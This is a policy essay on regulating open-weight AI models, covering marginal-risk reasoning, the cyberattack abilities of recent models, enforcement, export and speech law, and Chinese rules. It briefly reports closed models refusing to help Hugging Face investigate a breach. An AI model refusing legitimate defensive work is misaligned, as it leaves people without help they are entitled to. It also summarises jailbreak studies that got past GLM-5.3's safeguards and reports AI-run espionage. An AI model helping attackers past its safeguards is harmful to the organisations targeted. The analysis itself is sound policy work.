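Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) set out the case for judging open weights by their marginal risk in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They reasoned that restricting open weights can prevent only the harm that people couldn't have caused anyway, so evidence that a model could help an attacker is not enough to justify a restriction. Their framework for judging the added harm has six steps:

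1. Identify the threat, including who would attack and how.
2. Work out how large the risk already is without open models.
3. Work out how well existing defences deal with it.
4. Look for evidence of what open models add.
5. Judge how easily defenders could adapt to the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They used these steps to examine research on several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and bioweapons, and found the research insufficient to establish the marginal risk. Studies often disagreed because they covered different steps.

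Companies now use this reasoning to justify releases. Meta tested its Code World Model, which writes and analyses code, for catastrophic risks. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), by Meta's preparedness and AI security teams, concludes that the model adds no frontier risks "beyond those present in the current AI ecosystem". Meta gives this as its reason for publishing the weights.

Kimi K3.1 Pro is a good test case for a model that trails the frontier. A criminal gang that wants to break into a medium-sized company could already download GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, and could try to get help from closed models without being caught. Ordinary security measures would stop some of its attacks. K3.1 Pro adds the ability to get through a network with decent antivirus software about three times in ten, at least when no human defender is watching. Companies can adapt by securing their networks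 properly, as Zero Energy shows, but many will be slow to do so. The marginal risk looks modest for a well-run bank but considerable for a small hospital with old computers.

Under the framework, an open-weight model that leads the frontier is much more worrying. Attackers would gain every ability it has beyond the next best model. Defenders would get it on the same day, with no earlier closed model to help them prepare, and step 5 would go badly for anyone who patches slowly. As of early December 2026, no open-weight model leads in hacking, but one could lead in some other ability first. Moonshot reports that K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 58.2%.

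Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, disagrees that a leak of even a leading model would have been disastrous. He argued in the autumn that a leak of Mythos Preview in April would have been more like "an acceleration than a step change in risk". He pointed out that GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month with little public sign of unusual harm. October then brought so many serious vulnerabilities that people called it "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), he largely stood by his view but admitted to being nervous about it. He noted that finding an exploit is only one stage of an attack. A criminal with the Firefox exploit, for example, would still need to get people to visit the malicious page.

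Lambert is right that some predictions in April were too dramatic, but his comparison is weaker than it looks because GLM-5.3 arrived after defenders had used Mythos Preview for almost five months. A calm September is therefore weak evidence of what would have happened if everyone had got the same abilities in April, before defenders had started that work.

### Small additions and missing safeguards

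The marginal-risk argument is vulnerable when releases come quickly, because many small increases in risk can add up to a large one. At the end of 2025, no publicly tested model, open-weight or closed, had solved any of the multi-stage attack scenarios set by the security firm Irregular. GLM-5.2 also solved none. A month later, K3 became the first open-weight model to solve one, according to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. GLM-5.3 then completed 3 of 13 at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Each developer could truthfully say that its model added only a little to the existing risk.

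Defenders of the framework can reply that security improves between releases too, so the added risks don't simply accumulate. A flaw that K3 could exploit in July may be gone by November. This is a good reply where people patch quickly, but a model can apply the same hacking skill to flaws that haven't been fixed. Governments could measure each release against a fixed baseline, so that they notice a large total increase in risk even if no single developer caused it.

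The other main objection is that K3.1 Pro may add to what criminals can already use, even though its scores are similar to Mythos 5's. AISI switched off Mythos 5's safeguards for that test, which a criminal can't do. K3.1 Pro refused nothing when run as Moonshot offers it. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques all failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result, but CAISI and AISI also found few effective safeguards on Chinese models.

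The usual reply is that closed models' safeguards also fail. Skilled attackers have deceived closed models into helping them, so these models account for some of the existing risk. The right baseline is therefore what attackers can realistically get from a closed model before its provider notices. This is less than the model's full ability and, on current evidence, well below what anyone can get from a downloaded copy of K3.1 Pro.

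Open-weight models also help defenders, which the framework counts under step 5. Axios reports that after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, American closed models refused to help Hugging Face investigate, so it used GLM-5.2 instead. This is a reason to have some capable open-weight model available, but it doesn't show that every new one should skip testing. Ament and colleagues, who know the Firefox results best, make no claim about whether open-weight models favour attackers or defenders overall.

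### Documented misuse

The best-known case of people using AI to run a cyberattack involved a closed model. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organisations. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes this as the first large espionage campaign conducted almost entirely by AI. Anthropic discovered the campaign because it could monitor the attackers' accounts, which it then banned. Booz Allen also mentions suspected Chinese attackers who reportedly used autonomous tools against several government organisations in an Asian country in August 2026, but doesn't name the model.

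People have misused open-weight models too. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team described malware called LAMEHUG, which used one of Alibaba's Qwen models to write commands for searching infected computers. Investigators could identify the model because the malware contacted it through Hugging Face's hosted service. The harm from image models is well established. In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, reported that offenders were making child abuse images with software they had downloaded and could run offline.

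Counting these cases would not show which kind of model criminals use more. If attackers misused closed and open-weight models 100 times each, and investigators traced half of the closed cases but only one in twenty of the open-weight ones, the public record would show 50 closed cases and 5 open-weight ones. The detection rates are unknown, so nobody can correct for the difference. Even when a company hosts an open-weight model, it may not monitor it for misuse. Ament and colleagues set off no safeguards at any provider while building their Firefox attacks, although they had labelled the work a security exercise.

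It would be equally wrong to assume that a lot of misuse is hidden. Stolen money, leaked files and hospitals that can't open their records are hard to hide, whatever model the attackers used. If open-weight models had caused a catastrophe, people would know it had happened, though they might not know the cause. A more gradual increase in crime would be much harder to trace. For example, Lambert connects "Black October" with AI but doesn't say how much of it came from open-weight models, closed models or people working without either.

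## Enforcement: who can be reached before and after release

A rule about open-weight models works only if officials can make somebody follow it. Before release, they can go to the developer and the companies that rent it computers. After release, they have to turn to the sites that host the weights, the companies that run the model for customers, the downstream developers who modify it, and its users.

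| Who could act | US authority today | What it could achieve | How people could avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre renting out chips for training | Export licences for large supplies of computing to Chinese-owned companies | Slow or prevent the training of a model | Chinese chips, more efficient training, hidden ownership |
| Developer, before release | State transparency laws and case-by-case export orders, besides the voluntary review | Testing, delay or a decision not to publish | Publishing from another country |
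| Site offering the weights | No general duty to check models | Remove the easiest download | Foreign sites and file-sharing networks |
| Company serving the model | No general duty, though officials have considered one | Monitor requests and ban abusers | Renting bare machines to run a private copy |
| Downstream developer | Ordinary liability and rules for particular products | Make products safer | Reposting altered weights anonymously |
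| End user | Criminal law | Punish and deter attackers | Hiding, or living abroad |

### From training to use

Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips, which are hard to hide and mostly depend on American technology. The US uses this dependence in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an export rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security that took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to overseas data centres that sell significant amounts of computing to Chinese companies. A company counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), so a Chinese lab can't avoid the rule by setting up a subsidiary in Singapore.

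The rule can make a model harder to train, but it doesn't distinguish safe models from dangerous ones, and its effect is uncertain. A July 2026 article in Lawfare, an American site on law and national security, calls the earlier chip controls "a cautionary tale, not a template" because the Chinese labs narrowed the gap during three years of tightening. The controls may still have slowed them, since the gap might have closed faster without them.

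Before release, the developer is the best party to regulate because it has the only copy of the model and can test, delay or abandon the release. After release, officials could turn first to the site that offers the download. MacCarthy argues that a US ban could reach Hugging Face and the big cloud companies, and that this would push a dangerous model out of ordinary use. He compares the objection that criminals would get the weights anyway to the saying that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns, but governments ban many things that some people still obtain.

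MacCarthy is right that inconvenience deters people, but the gun comparison is weaker, because each gun has to be made and smuggled, while one surviving copy of a file can supply everyone. In February 2023, Meta offered its first Llama model only to approved researchers. Within about a week, someone had posted the weights on a file-sharing network, and Meta's takedown notices removed links but not the copies. A site can recognise an exact copy by its digital fingerprint, but changing a single weight changes the fingerprint.

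Running a large model is harder than copying it. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes, and Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so holding the whole model in memory takes at least 12 chips. Most criminals would have to rent these machines, so officials could also approach the company that provides them. What that company can see depends on the service it sells. A company that serves K3 through an API receives every request and could look for attacks, while a cloud company that rents out bare machines normally doesn't see what its customers run on them. Strict duties on API companies could therefore push careful attackers towards bare machines. API companies would still catch careless attackers, who face little checking today. Smaller models fit on a few chips, so attackers can run them without renting machines.

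Regulators can easily reach downstream developers who sell a product under their own name. A company that builds a medical assistant on an open-weight model has to meet the rules for medical products. Someone who removes a model's refusals and reposts the model under a false name is much harder to find.

Criminal law applies to end users whichever model they use, but enforcement usually comes after the damage. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) also covers Scattered Spider, a group of young hackers. In July 2026, a British court sentenced two members to five and a half years each for a 2024 breach of London's transport authority. American prosecutors link the group to more than 100 intrusions and over $100 million in ransom payments. Police reached some of the attackers, but many victims had already paid.

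### Withdrawing a closed model

The June 2026 export order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shows how much easier a closed model is to control than an open-weight one. The order applied even to foreigners inside the United States. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that Anthropic disabled both models worldwide because it couldn't verify each user's nationality in real time.

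The order was effective, but it cut off American customers too. Its legal basis was open to dispute. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Commerce relied on two powers. One lets it place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other, under section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, lets it require licences where it sees a risk of use by foreign military intelligence.

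Customers of a hosted model receive its answers, not its weights, so it isn't obvious that giving them access exports anything. A June 2026 essay on the Harvard Law Review blog notes that under the regulations "theoretical or potential access" to technology doesn't count as releasing it. Commerce could reply that customers can extract a model's abilities through distillation. But the essay finds that the closest comparison in the rules, software, doesn't favour Commerce, because giving a foreigner in the United States a program's object code, the version a machine runs, is not a "deemed export".

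Unlike a closed model, an open-weight model is harder to withdraw in practice than in law. An order to Moonshot to withdraw Kimi K3 could be lawful, but every existing copy would still work.

### Export law and published weights

*The Open-Weight Paradox* criticises the AI Diffusion Rule for keeping export law's usual exclusion for "published" technology, which left most open models outside the controls. Software counts as published when its owner makes it publicly available without restricting its further spread, for example by posting it on an open website.

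The exclusion makes sense for most technology, because requiring a licence for something anyone can download would burden honest exporters without keeping it from anyone else. But it also lets a developer avoid export control by publishing a model's weights. While the weights are secret, Commerce can require a licence to send them to a foreign company. If the developer posts them for anyone to download, including that company, the exclusion normally applies.

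Commerce could narrow the exclusion by changing its regulations, as it has for some files used to make guns with 3D printers and similar machines. Since 2020, it has kept control over those files even when somebody posts them online. A similar exception for the most dangerous weights would give officials a legal basis to act against an American developer before it published them. The exception wouldn't cover weights that a Chinese company uploads in China, because those are not an American export.

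An article in Just Security, a law and policy site, argues that export controls on open models would destroy open access by forcing developers to check who their customers are, and would do little about domestic misuse. Both objections are correct about a lasting control, but they are weaker against a short licence period before publication, after which the developer could either post the weights for everyone or not release them.

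The Trump administration opposed such controls in its first year. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote in August 2025 that a year earlier "policymakers in DC were debating a ban on open weight models," and he presented the administration's policy as the opposite (Export Compliance Daily, *White House Official*, 2025). By July 2026 he was accusing Moonshot of distillation.

Khawam concludes that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, and that export controls can still work, "but only at the right chokepoints". By that reasoning, the best chokepoints are the chips needed for training and the weights before publication, because a few identifiable companies hold them and others can't easily copy them. Large hosting services are a weaker chokepoint because users can find alternatives, even though a government can identify the services.

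### Whether weights are speech

A law that stopped an American developer from publishing weights would face a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, rules that require official permission before someone can publish.

The closest precedent is Daniel Bernstein's challenge in the 1990s to a rule that required a licence to publish his encryption program, Snuffle. A federal district court held that its source code, the text that programmers write and read, was speech. In 1999 an appeals panel agreed, but did not extend its reasoning to object code. The appeals court later withdrew that decision, and Mark and Scher (2025) stress in *Governing AI R&D* that the case is not binding precedent. They expect courts to protect a model's algorithms but probably not its weights.

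The argument against First Amendment protection for model weights is that people don't read them. *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) argues that people use source code to express ideas to each other, whereas weights work mainly as instructions to a machine. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* adds that a safety law would restrict weights "because of what they do", and that courts have repeatedly upheld such restrictions even on source code. In 2001, for example, a federal appeals court accepted that a program for breaking DVD copy protection was speech, but upheld an order against posting it because the order targeted what the program did.

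Another essay in Lawfare takes the opposing view, arguing that language models are models of expressive activity and have a clear claim to count as "pure speech". A law restricting them would then face strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that it has a compelling reason and restricts no more than necessary. The essay concedes that this argument is contestable and still accepts some regulation of AI systems.

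Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, argues that the First Amendment protects a model's outputs on two other grounds: Americans have a right to receive information, whatever its source, and AI companies make editorial choices when they select training data and set a model's goals. The first ground matters for Chinese models because a foreign company abroad can't claim First Amendment rights, but its American users can.

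The argument from function seems stronger for a narrow law. A court could uphold a limit on models that write working exploits and leave open whether every set of weights is speech. The argument would fail if officials banned a model for repeating Chinese propaganda, because they would be objecting to what it expressed.

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech, but would still build First Amendment protections into any licensing system. This is sensible, because a law with those protections could survive even if courts ruled that weights are speech.

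The Supreme Court set out the main protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them. Applied to weights, they would mean roughly the following:

- The agency must decide within a short, fixed time.
- If it refuses, a court must be able to rule promptly.
- The agency must go to court and prove its case, so that the developer doesn't have to prove that publication is harmless.

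Later cases also require clear standards, so that officials can't refuse whomever they like. The August framework would meet few of these conditions if Congress made it compulsory as written. Thirty days may be short enough, but companies briefed on the terms couldn't tell what "state-of-the-art" meant, and the June order gives them no right they could enforce in court. The framework avoids this problem only while it remains truly voluntary.

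Mark and Scher think a licensing system with proper procedures would probably survive a legal challenge. They see administrative law as a larger obstacle, because courts expect Congress to clearly authorise a policy of this size, so an agency can't base it on a vague older statute. They also warn that ordinary rule-making may be too slow for AI.

### What a ban on Chinese models would involve

In *Where the Weight Lies*, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) ask what a ban on open-weight models would look like, whether anyone could implement it, and what it would mean for digital sovereignty, a country's control over the technology it depends on. A government could ban its own agencies from using a model, companies from hosting it, or everyone from downloading it. Each of these bans affects more people than the one before and has a weaker legal basis.

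Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, finds that every restriction Congress has enacted works through the government's own purchasing. In December 2025, for example, the annual defence bill ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems within 30 days. Sharma doubts that a ban on downloading models would be lawful.

Purchasing rules avoid most of the speech problem because the government is choosing what it uses itself. They can also influence its suppliers. But it is hard to decide what counts as a Chinese model. A contractor might fine-tune Qwen and rename it, or train an American model partly on Kimi's output, as Thinking Machines did. A ban that covers only the original files is easy to avoid, and one that covers every derived model would require records that many developers don't have.

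The administration has considered several measures for private companies. Axios describes a 2025 draft order that would let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. No host could honestly guarantee that, so large cloud companies would probably stop offering the models. Requiring hosts to keep logs and investigate signs of abuse would be more useful. The requirement would also apply to American models, and would give officials some of the oversight they already have over closed models.

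Officials have also threatened to put Moonshot on the Entity List. The list legally restricts what people may export to a company, and downloading a public file sends the company nothing, though Axios describes a listing as effectively cutting off American access. A listing could still hurt Moonshot by making chips harder to buy, and could deter large American hosts from signing the separate agreement that Moonshot's licence requires of them.

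Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that sanctions are also "on the table". The emergency-powers law behind most sanctions exempts trade in "information or informational materials", and in 2020 courts relied on that exemption to block an attempt to ban TikTok. It is unsettled whether model weights qualify. Congress later passed a law specifically against TikTok, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 2025, mainly because the app collected data on Americans. That reasoning would apply much better to Moonshot's own app than to a copy of Kimi K3 on an American company's servers, which needn't send any data to China.

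A ban would also have drawbacks for defenders. Uren says American companies choose Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, run on the companies' own hardware, and are good at security work. He opposes an outright ban for these reasons, although he expects both governments to tighten their rules.

Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes letting any model onto the American market if it passes tests for hacking, bioweapons and loss of human control. MacCarthy wants the same condition and thinks it would strengthen the American position in talks with China. Requiring tests is fairer than a ban based on nationality, but officials would enforce the requirement through the same hosts and cloud companies. This would keep a model that failed the tests out of most American products, but a determined attacker could still get it.

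### China's policy on open weights

The Chinese government can reach the developers of most leading open-weight models before they publish, and in October 2026 it began writing rules for doing so. President Xi Jinping had endorsed open source in a July speech that also called for security and "controllability". In August, Webster (2026) cited the speech in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* and argued that China had not yet decided how to balance openness with control.

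The October draft strongly favours openness for now. It adds 23 AI technologies to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted technology exports. Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) reports that the restricted group includes models with more than 2 trillion parameters. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion, exceeds that threshold, but the draft exempts technology that is already public.

New open releases get an automatic licence. According to China’s Ministry of Commerce's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a set of answers to reporters, a developer can in effect publish as soon as it has filed the paperwork. The ministry treats other ways of offering a model abroad as follows:

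| How a company offers a restricted model abroad | Treatment in the Chinese draft |
|---|---|
| Publishing the weights | Controlled, with an automatic licence |
| Installing the model on a foreign customer's machines | Controlled |
| Installing it on the company's own overseas cloud | Controlled, with an automatic licence available |
| Giving access through an API, app or website | Not controlled |

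China's approach is almost the reverse of American practice. Commerce's June order treated access to a hosted model as an export, while published weights normally fall outside US export law. China's test is whether the technology itself leaves the country, so it applies to weights but not to a model's answers to customers' questions.

Companies have had to register certain technology exports since 16 October, before the final catalogue takes effect. The announcement by China's Ministry of Commerce, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号 就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》公开征求意见并对相关技术出口实施临时登记管理* (2026), lists what they must report, mainly the technology's sender, recipient, destination, purpose and value. The list does not include safety test results, so the government learns of a release through registration but not how dangerous the model is.

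Companies have got through the process quickly. On 22 October, an account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had registered for open release and overseas licensing (*China won't stop its AI from going global*, 2026). The account said companies could carry on selling abroad "as usual" (Stan, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, 2026).

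The government could later make an automatic licence harder to get. Catherine Thorbecke's Straits Times column *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) concludes that Beijing isn't stopping the flow of models now but is making clear that it can. If it did, countries and companies that build on Chinese weights would keep the versions they have but lose the next ones. *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, from the American security think tank CNAS, treats the subject as a matter of AI sovereignty.

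Parts of the draft overlap with American concerns. It would prohibit the export of technology for generating malicious code with AI and restrict AI-assisted searches for software flaws. The ministry warns that such tools could reach "non-state actors", and GLM-5.3 is very good at finding flaws. The ministry's answers don't explain how officials would classify a general-purpose model with these skills. China could hold back the weights that worry Washington most if officials applied the restrictions strictly, but if they gave every open release an automatic licence, the restriction on flaw-finding would hardly affect open-weight models.

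Diplomacy could help settle this. MacCarthy notes that the two countries already cooperate against online child abuse and scam centres, and he wanted the AI safety talks due to start in September to cover dangerous models. In a modest first agreement, each government might promise to warn the other before a very capable hacking model is released publicly. Both now have some way to learn of such releases in advance, though the American one doesn't cover open models. The threatened sanctions make agreement harder. China's Commerce Ministry flatly rejected the distillation charges in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, translated by CSET.

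### Whether coverage would burden only American developers

Opponents of covering open-weight models argue that American rules would slow American developers while Chinese developers ignored them, and that users would switch to Chinese models while attackers lost nothing. The July Lawfare article gives this worry some support. Chinese open-weight models, it reports, rose from less than 2% of traffic on OpenRouter in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among its top models in 2026. OpenRouter's customers are not typical, because many large companies buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, but the shift shows that users can change suppliers quickly.

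The strength of the argument depends on the duty. Suppose an American company wants to publish a model that is no better at hacking than GLM-5.3. Forbidding the release would hurt the company and protect almost nobody, since attackers already have GLM-5.3. Requiring a few weeks of testing would hurt the company much less. A month's delay matters when rivals release new models every few months, but Z.ai chose to delay GLM-5.3 by two weeks and remained competitive.

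The argument is much weaker when the American model would be the first with a new ability. Withholding it keeps that ability from attackers until someone else publishes a comparable model, which could give defenders months to prepare. A rule could therefore require tests for every model above a threshold, but let officials delay publication only when no comparable weights, from China or elsewhere, are already public.

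Foreign developers are also less free to ignore rules than the argument implies. A Chinese company that sells API access in Europe earns income there, and the EU can restrict its service. The US can similarly restrict companies that host Chinese models for American customers. Neither measure reaches a developer that publishes weights and wants nothing in return, but Moonshot sells API access, and Sharma writes that its income from those sales has reportedly tripled since it released Kimi K3.

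CAISI can test downloadable models without their developers' consent, so an American scheme could put foreign models through the same tests as domestic ones, at the government's expense. Companies could use the results to learn which models to avoid and which attacks to prepare for, and buyers could use them to compare Chinese and American models on equal terms. The results would also show whether a model that an American developer wanted to publish would add anything new.

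Such testing comes too late to stop the release, and it informs outsiders only if officials let CAISI publish the results. Testers also need expensive machines for the largest models, and they may miss abilities that later training brings out. These limits on what a government can learn and do about a foreign model are no reason to learn less about a domestic one while the developer still has the only copy.

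## Release decisions: developers' policies, incentives and the proposed rules

While a developer has the only copy of a model, it can largely decide for itself whether to publish the weights. Neither European nor state law requires it to wait for approval, and the American review reportedly excludes open models. The decision therefore depends mostly on what the developer expects to gain and what its safety policy allows.

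### When developers would hold a model back

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers twelve developers, including Meta, Nvidia and Cohere, which all publish weights, but no Chinese companies. Most of the policies set capability thresholds. Under these policies, the developer tests a model for dangerous abilities, adds safeguards if the results cross a threshold, and withholds the model only if it can't make the safeguards work.

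OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, has two levels. A model rated High could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI will deploy it only with safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk. A model rated Critical could open new routes to severe harm, and needs safeguards even during development. The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework names Critical Capability Levels for dangers such as biological weapons and hacking. Before general release, a model that reaches one of these levels needs a documented argument that its risks are acceptable.

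Neither company set a separate level for open weights in those versions. Open-weight and closed releases still differ sharply in practice, because many of the safeguards a company would rely on for a High model, such as monitoring accounts, work only on a hosted service.

Meta deals with open weights more explicitly. In April 2026, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* replaced a policy from February 2025 and changed what happens at each level:

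| Risk level | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Stop | Develop with mitigations |
| High | Do not release | Deploy with mitigations |
| Moderate or lower | Release | Deploy |

Meta also changed the main test for a High rating from whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe to whether it could "substantially contribute" to one. More models should therefore count as High, but a High rating no longer rules out release.

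Meta applies these standards to open, API and closed releases alike, as it explained in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), but it tests a model differently if it is considering publishing the weights. It assumes attackers can train the model further, and it trains the model in the dangerous subject to find the upper limit of its ability. Safeguards must then bring the risk down to moderate. A skilled attacker who has the weights can eventually defeat any known safeguard, so if Meta follows its policy strictly, the old ban on releasing High models still applies to open weights. The 2026 change mainly makes closed models easier to release.

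Meta's example of how it would rate a model's hacking ability starts with simple exercises that have one target and few defences, with ten attempts allowed at each. Meta would rate a model Moderate or lower if it solves less than 75% in every category. A model that reaches 75% in any category counts as High until Meta has tested it on harder problems. The rating stays High if, for instance, the model takes over a realistic company network in one of ten attempts without setting off an alarm, or produces a working attack on a critical flaw in popular software.

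GLM-5.3 might well reach that level, given its attacks on Firefox. Meta couldn't easily use GLM-5.3 to justify an equally capable model of its own, because Meta's policy compares the cost of an attack with what would be feasible without any frontier AI. OpenAI, by contrast, may relax its requirements if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, as long as it announces the change and judges that this won't meaningfully add to the overall risk.

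Meta's example for biology is much less demanding. A model above the moderate level would have to refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time on a set of dangerous questions, and at least 40% of the time under a typical range of attacks. The same 40% score gives much less protection when the weights are open, because a hosted service can ban an attacker, while someone with the weights can keep trying. Meta says it may demand more if the way it releases a model raises the risk, but it gives no figure for open weights.

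### OpenAI's decision on gpt-oss

The two gpt-oss models were OpenAI's first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. In January 2025 Sam Altman said he thought the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source, and in March he announced plans for an open model. OpenAI postponed it twice. Altman explained the second delay, in July, by saying that the company needed more safety tests and that weights "can't be pulled back" once they are out.

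After testing a deliberately altered version of gpt-oss, OpenAI rated the model below High and published its weights on 5 August 2025 under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Two days later it launched GPT-5, which it treated as High in biology and kept closed, with filters and account monitoring. If gpt-oss had been as capable in biology as GPT-5, OpenAI would have needed safeguards that survive fine-tuning, which it did not have.

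The decision was also commercially easy, because the larger gpt-oss model was about as capable as o4-mini, which OpenAI had been selling since April and was about to replace. It is still unknown whether OpenAI would withhold a valuable open-weight model that failed the tests if it had publicly promised to release it and rivals were already publishing theirs.

### Meta's choice among the Muse models

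Meta has been less consistent about openness. In 2024 Mark Zuckerberg wrote that open source was "necessary for a positive AI future", but he also said on a podcast that a significant change in capabilities might make it unsafe to publish a model (Fortune, 2025). In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark, the first model from its new Superintelligence Labs, as a closed model. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) describes the launch as a clean break from the open Llama models, though Zuckerberg promised new open models.

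Meta launched Muse Spark 1.2 in August, again with closed weights. Five days later, according to Futurum Group's *Meta Reopens Its Models*, it committed to publishing the weights and released Muse Glimmer, a much smaller model with 30 billion parameters, under Apache 2.0. Meta published the Muse Spark 1.2 weights on 15 October under the name Muse Spark Open. The title of PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms that the two are the same model.

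Meta kept its newer and stronger model, Muse Wonder, closed. Alexandr Wang of Meta said the company generally doesn't open its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). He didn't describe a test that Muse Wonder had failed, so it isn't clear how much of the decision was about safety.

Meta also had a strong commercial reason. In *The Future is for Everyone*, an open letter Meta published on 10 August, Zuckerberg wrote that AI innovations spread within months and that even a two-month lead is "incredibly valuable". Publishing the weights of Muse Wonder would have ended any such lead immediately. Meta offered version 1.2 as a closed model for about ten weeks before releasing the weights, and by then it had a better product to sell.

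The published safety case for Muse Spark Open was thin. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) reports that the model had extra safety training because its weights would be open, that tests showed "strong safeguards", and that it met the release thresholds of the Superintelligence Scaling Framework, as Meta now calls its policy. Safety training is the safeguard that users can remove most easily. Testing the model after training it to be dangerous, which the April policy requires, would give better reason for confidence. Meta put detailed results in the model card but promised the full evaluation report only "soon", so anyone could download the weights before the report was available.

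Under Meta's April policy, the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk could approve a release. Zuckerberg's August letter has since given the company's independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria and review whether each release meets them. This is a real check on an executive who wants to publish quickly, though Zuckerberg controls the company and the directors depend on its staff to explain the test results.

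Neither OpenAI nor Meta has published the weights of its best model. Each has released an open-weight model about as capable as something it already offered, at a point when secrecy was worth less to the company. Neither has yet had to apply its policy in the hard case, where it wants to publish its strongest model.

### Whether an exemption rewards publishing

If a review covers only closed models, a developer could avoid it by publishing the weights. The rule would then push the most capable models towards a release that nobody can reverse. This fear is reasonable, but the evidence for it is weak, because there is no public account of a company publishing a model's weights to escape the American review.

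Meta's staff heard the terms of the framework, including the exemption, on 4 August, and on 10 August Meta committed to opening Muse Spark 1.2. The timing is weak evidence that the exemption influenced the decision, because the model was already available to the public, so there was no pre-release review left to avoid, and Meta had promised open models in April, before the executive order existed.

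A leading lab also has a financial reason not to publish a model just to avoid the review. The review takes up to 30 days, while publishing permanently gives up the exclusive right to sell the model. A company whose best model earns billions of dollars would hardly give that up to save a month. The exemption is more likely to sway a developer that was already inclined to publish, or one choosing between a hosted trial and an immediate download. This is conjecture based on developers' incentives, which also suggest that the effect would grow if Congress made the review longer or compulsory.

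Europe offers a second test, because the AI Act has excused some open-source developers from paperwork since 2025. Kitson connects the release of Muse Spark Open with this exemption. The connection is doubtful. Meta published the model under its own licence with "limited commercial terms", and the Commission's guidelines rule out licences that put extra conditions on large users. The model may also be above the compute threshold at which the exemption ends. It uses 42 billion parameters for each token, so the amount of training data that would take it to the line is:

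10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 42 × 10⁹) ≈ 4 × 10¹³ tokens

That is 40 trillion tokens, not much more than the 28.5 trillion Z.ai reported for GLM-5. Later training also counts. Muse Glimmer, with its Apache licence and smaller size, is a much better candidate for the exemption. But relief from some documentation is a very small incentive to give away a model that cost millions to train.

### Whether coverage deters developers or drives users abroad

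Covering open-weight models could instead discourage small developers from releasing them. Hedlin notes that some of these companies already find it hard to raise money because investors doubt that a firm can profit from weights it gives away. A required test would add cost and delay, though how much is hard to establish because developers rarely publish what their worst-case testing costs. Thinking Machines, a start-up, still published Inkling after outside testing, which is one counterexample. A threshold would also spare most small developers, whose models are nowhere near the frontier, so the risk falls mainly on the few small companies with very capable models.

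There is better evidence that users switch to foreign models easily. In the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026), Gupta, Fuller and Speer call Chinese labs the "global default" for open-weight AI. They attribute this mainly to price and to irregular American releases, which make it hard for developers to plan around the next version.

If they are right, regulation played little part in developers' move to Qwen and DeepSeek, which happened while the United States had no safety review of open models. A new rule could make the problem worse, but removing a rule wouldn't bring those users back. Zuckerberg gives no figures to support his forecast that even a month's delay "could add significant risk to American leadership." Meta's own ten-week wait suggests that a developer can absorb a delay of that length when it chooses to.

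### The case for openness

People favour open weights for several reasons besides beating China, including privacy. A law firm can search its clients' files with a model on its own machines, without sending any data to an outside company. The law firm Mishcon de Reya lists sensitive data analysis, regulated work and authorised security testing among the uses that need open models.

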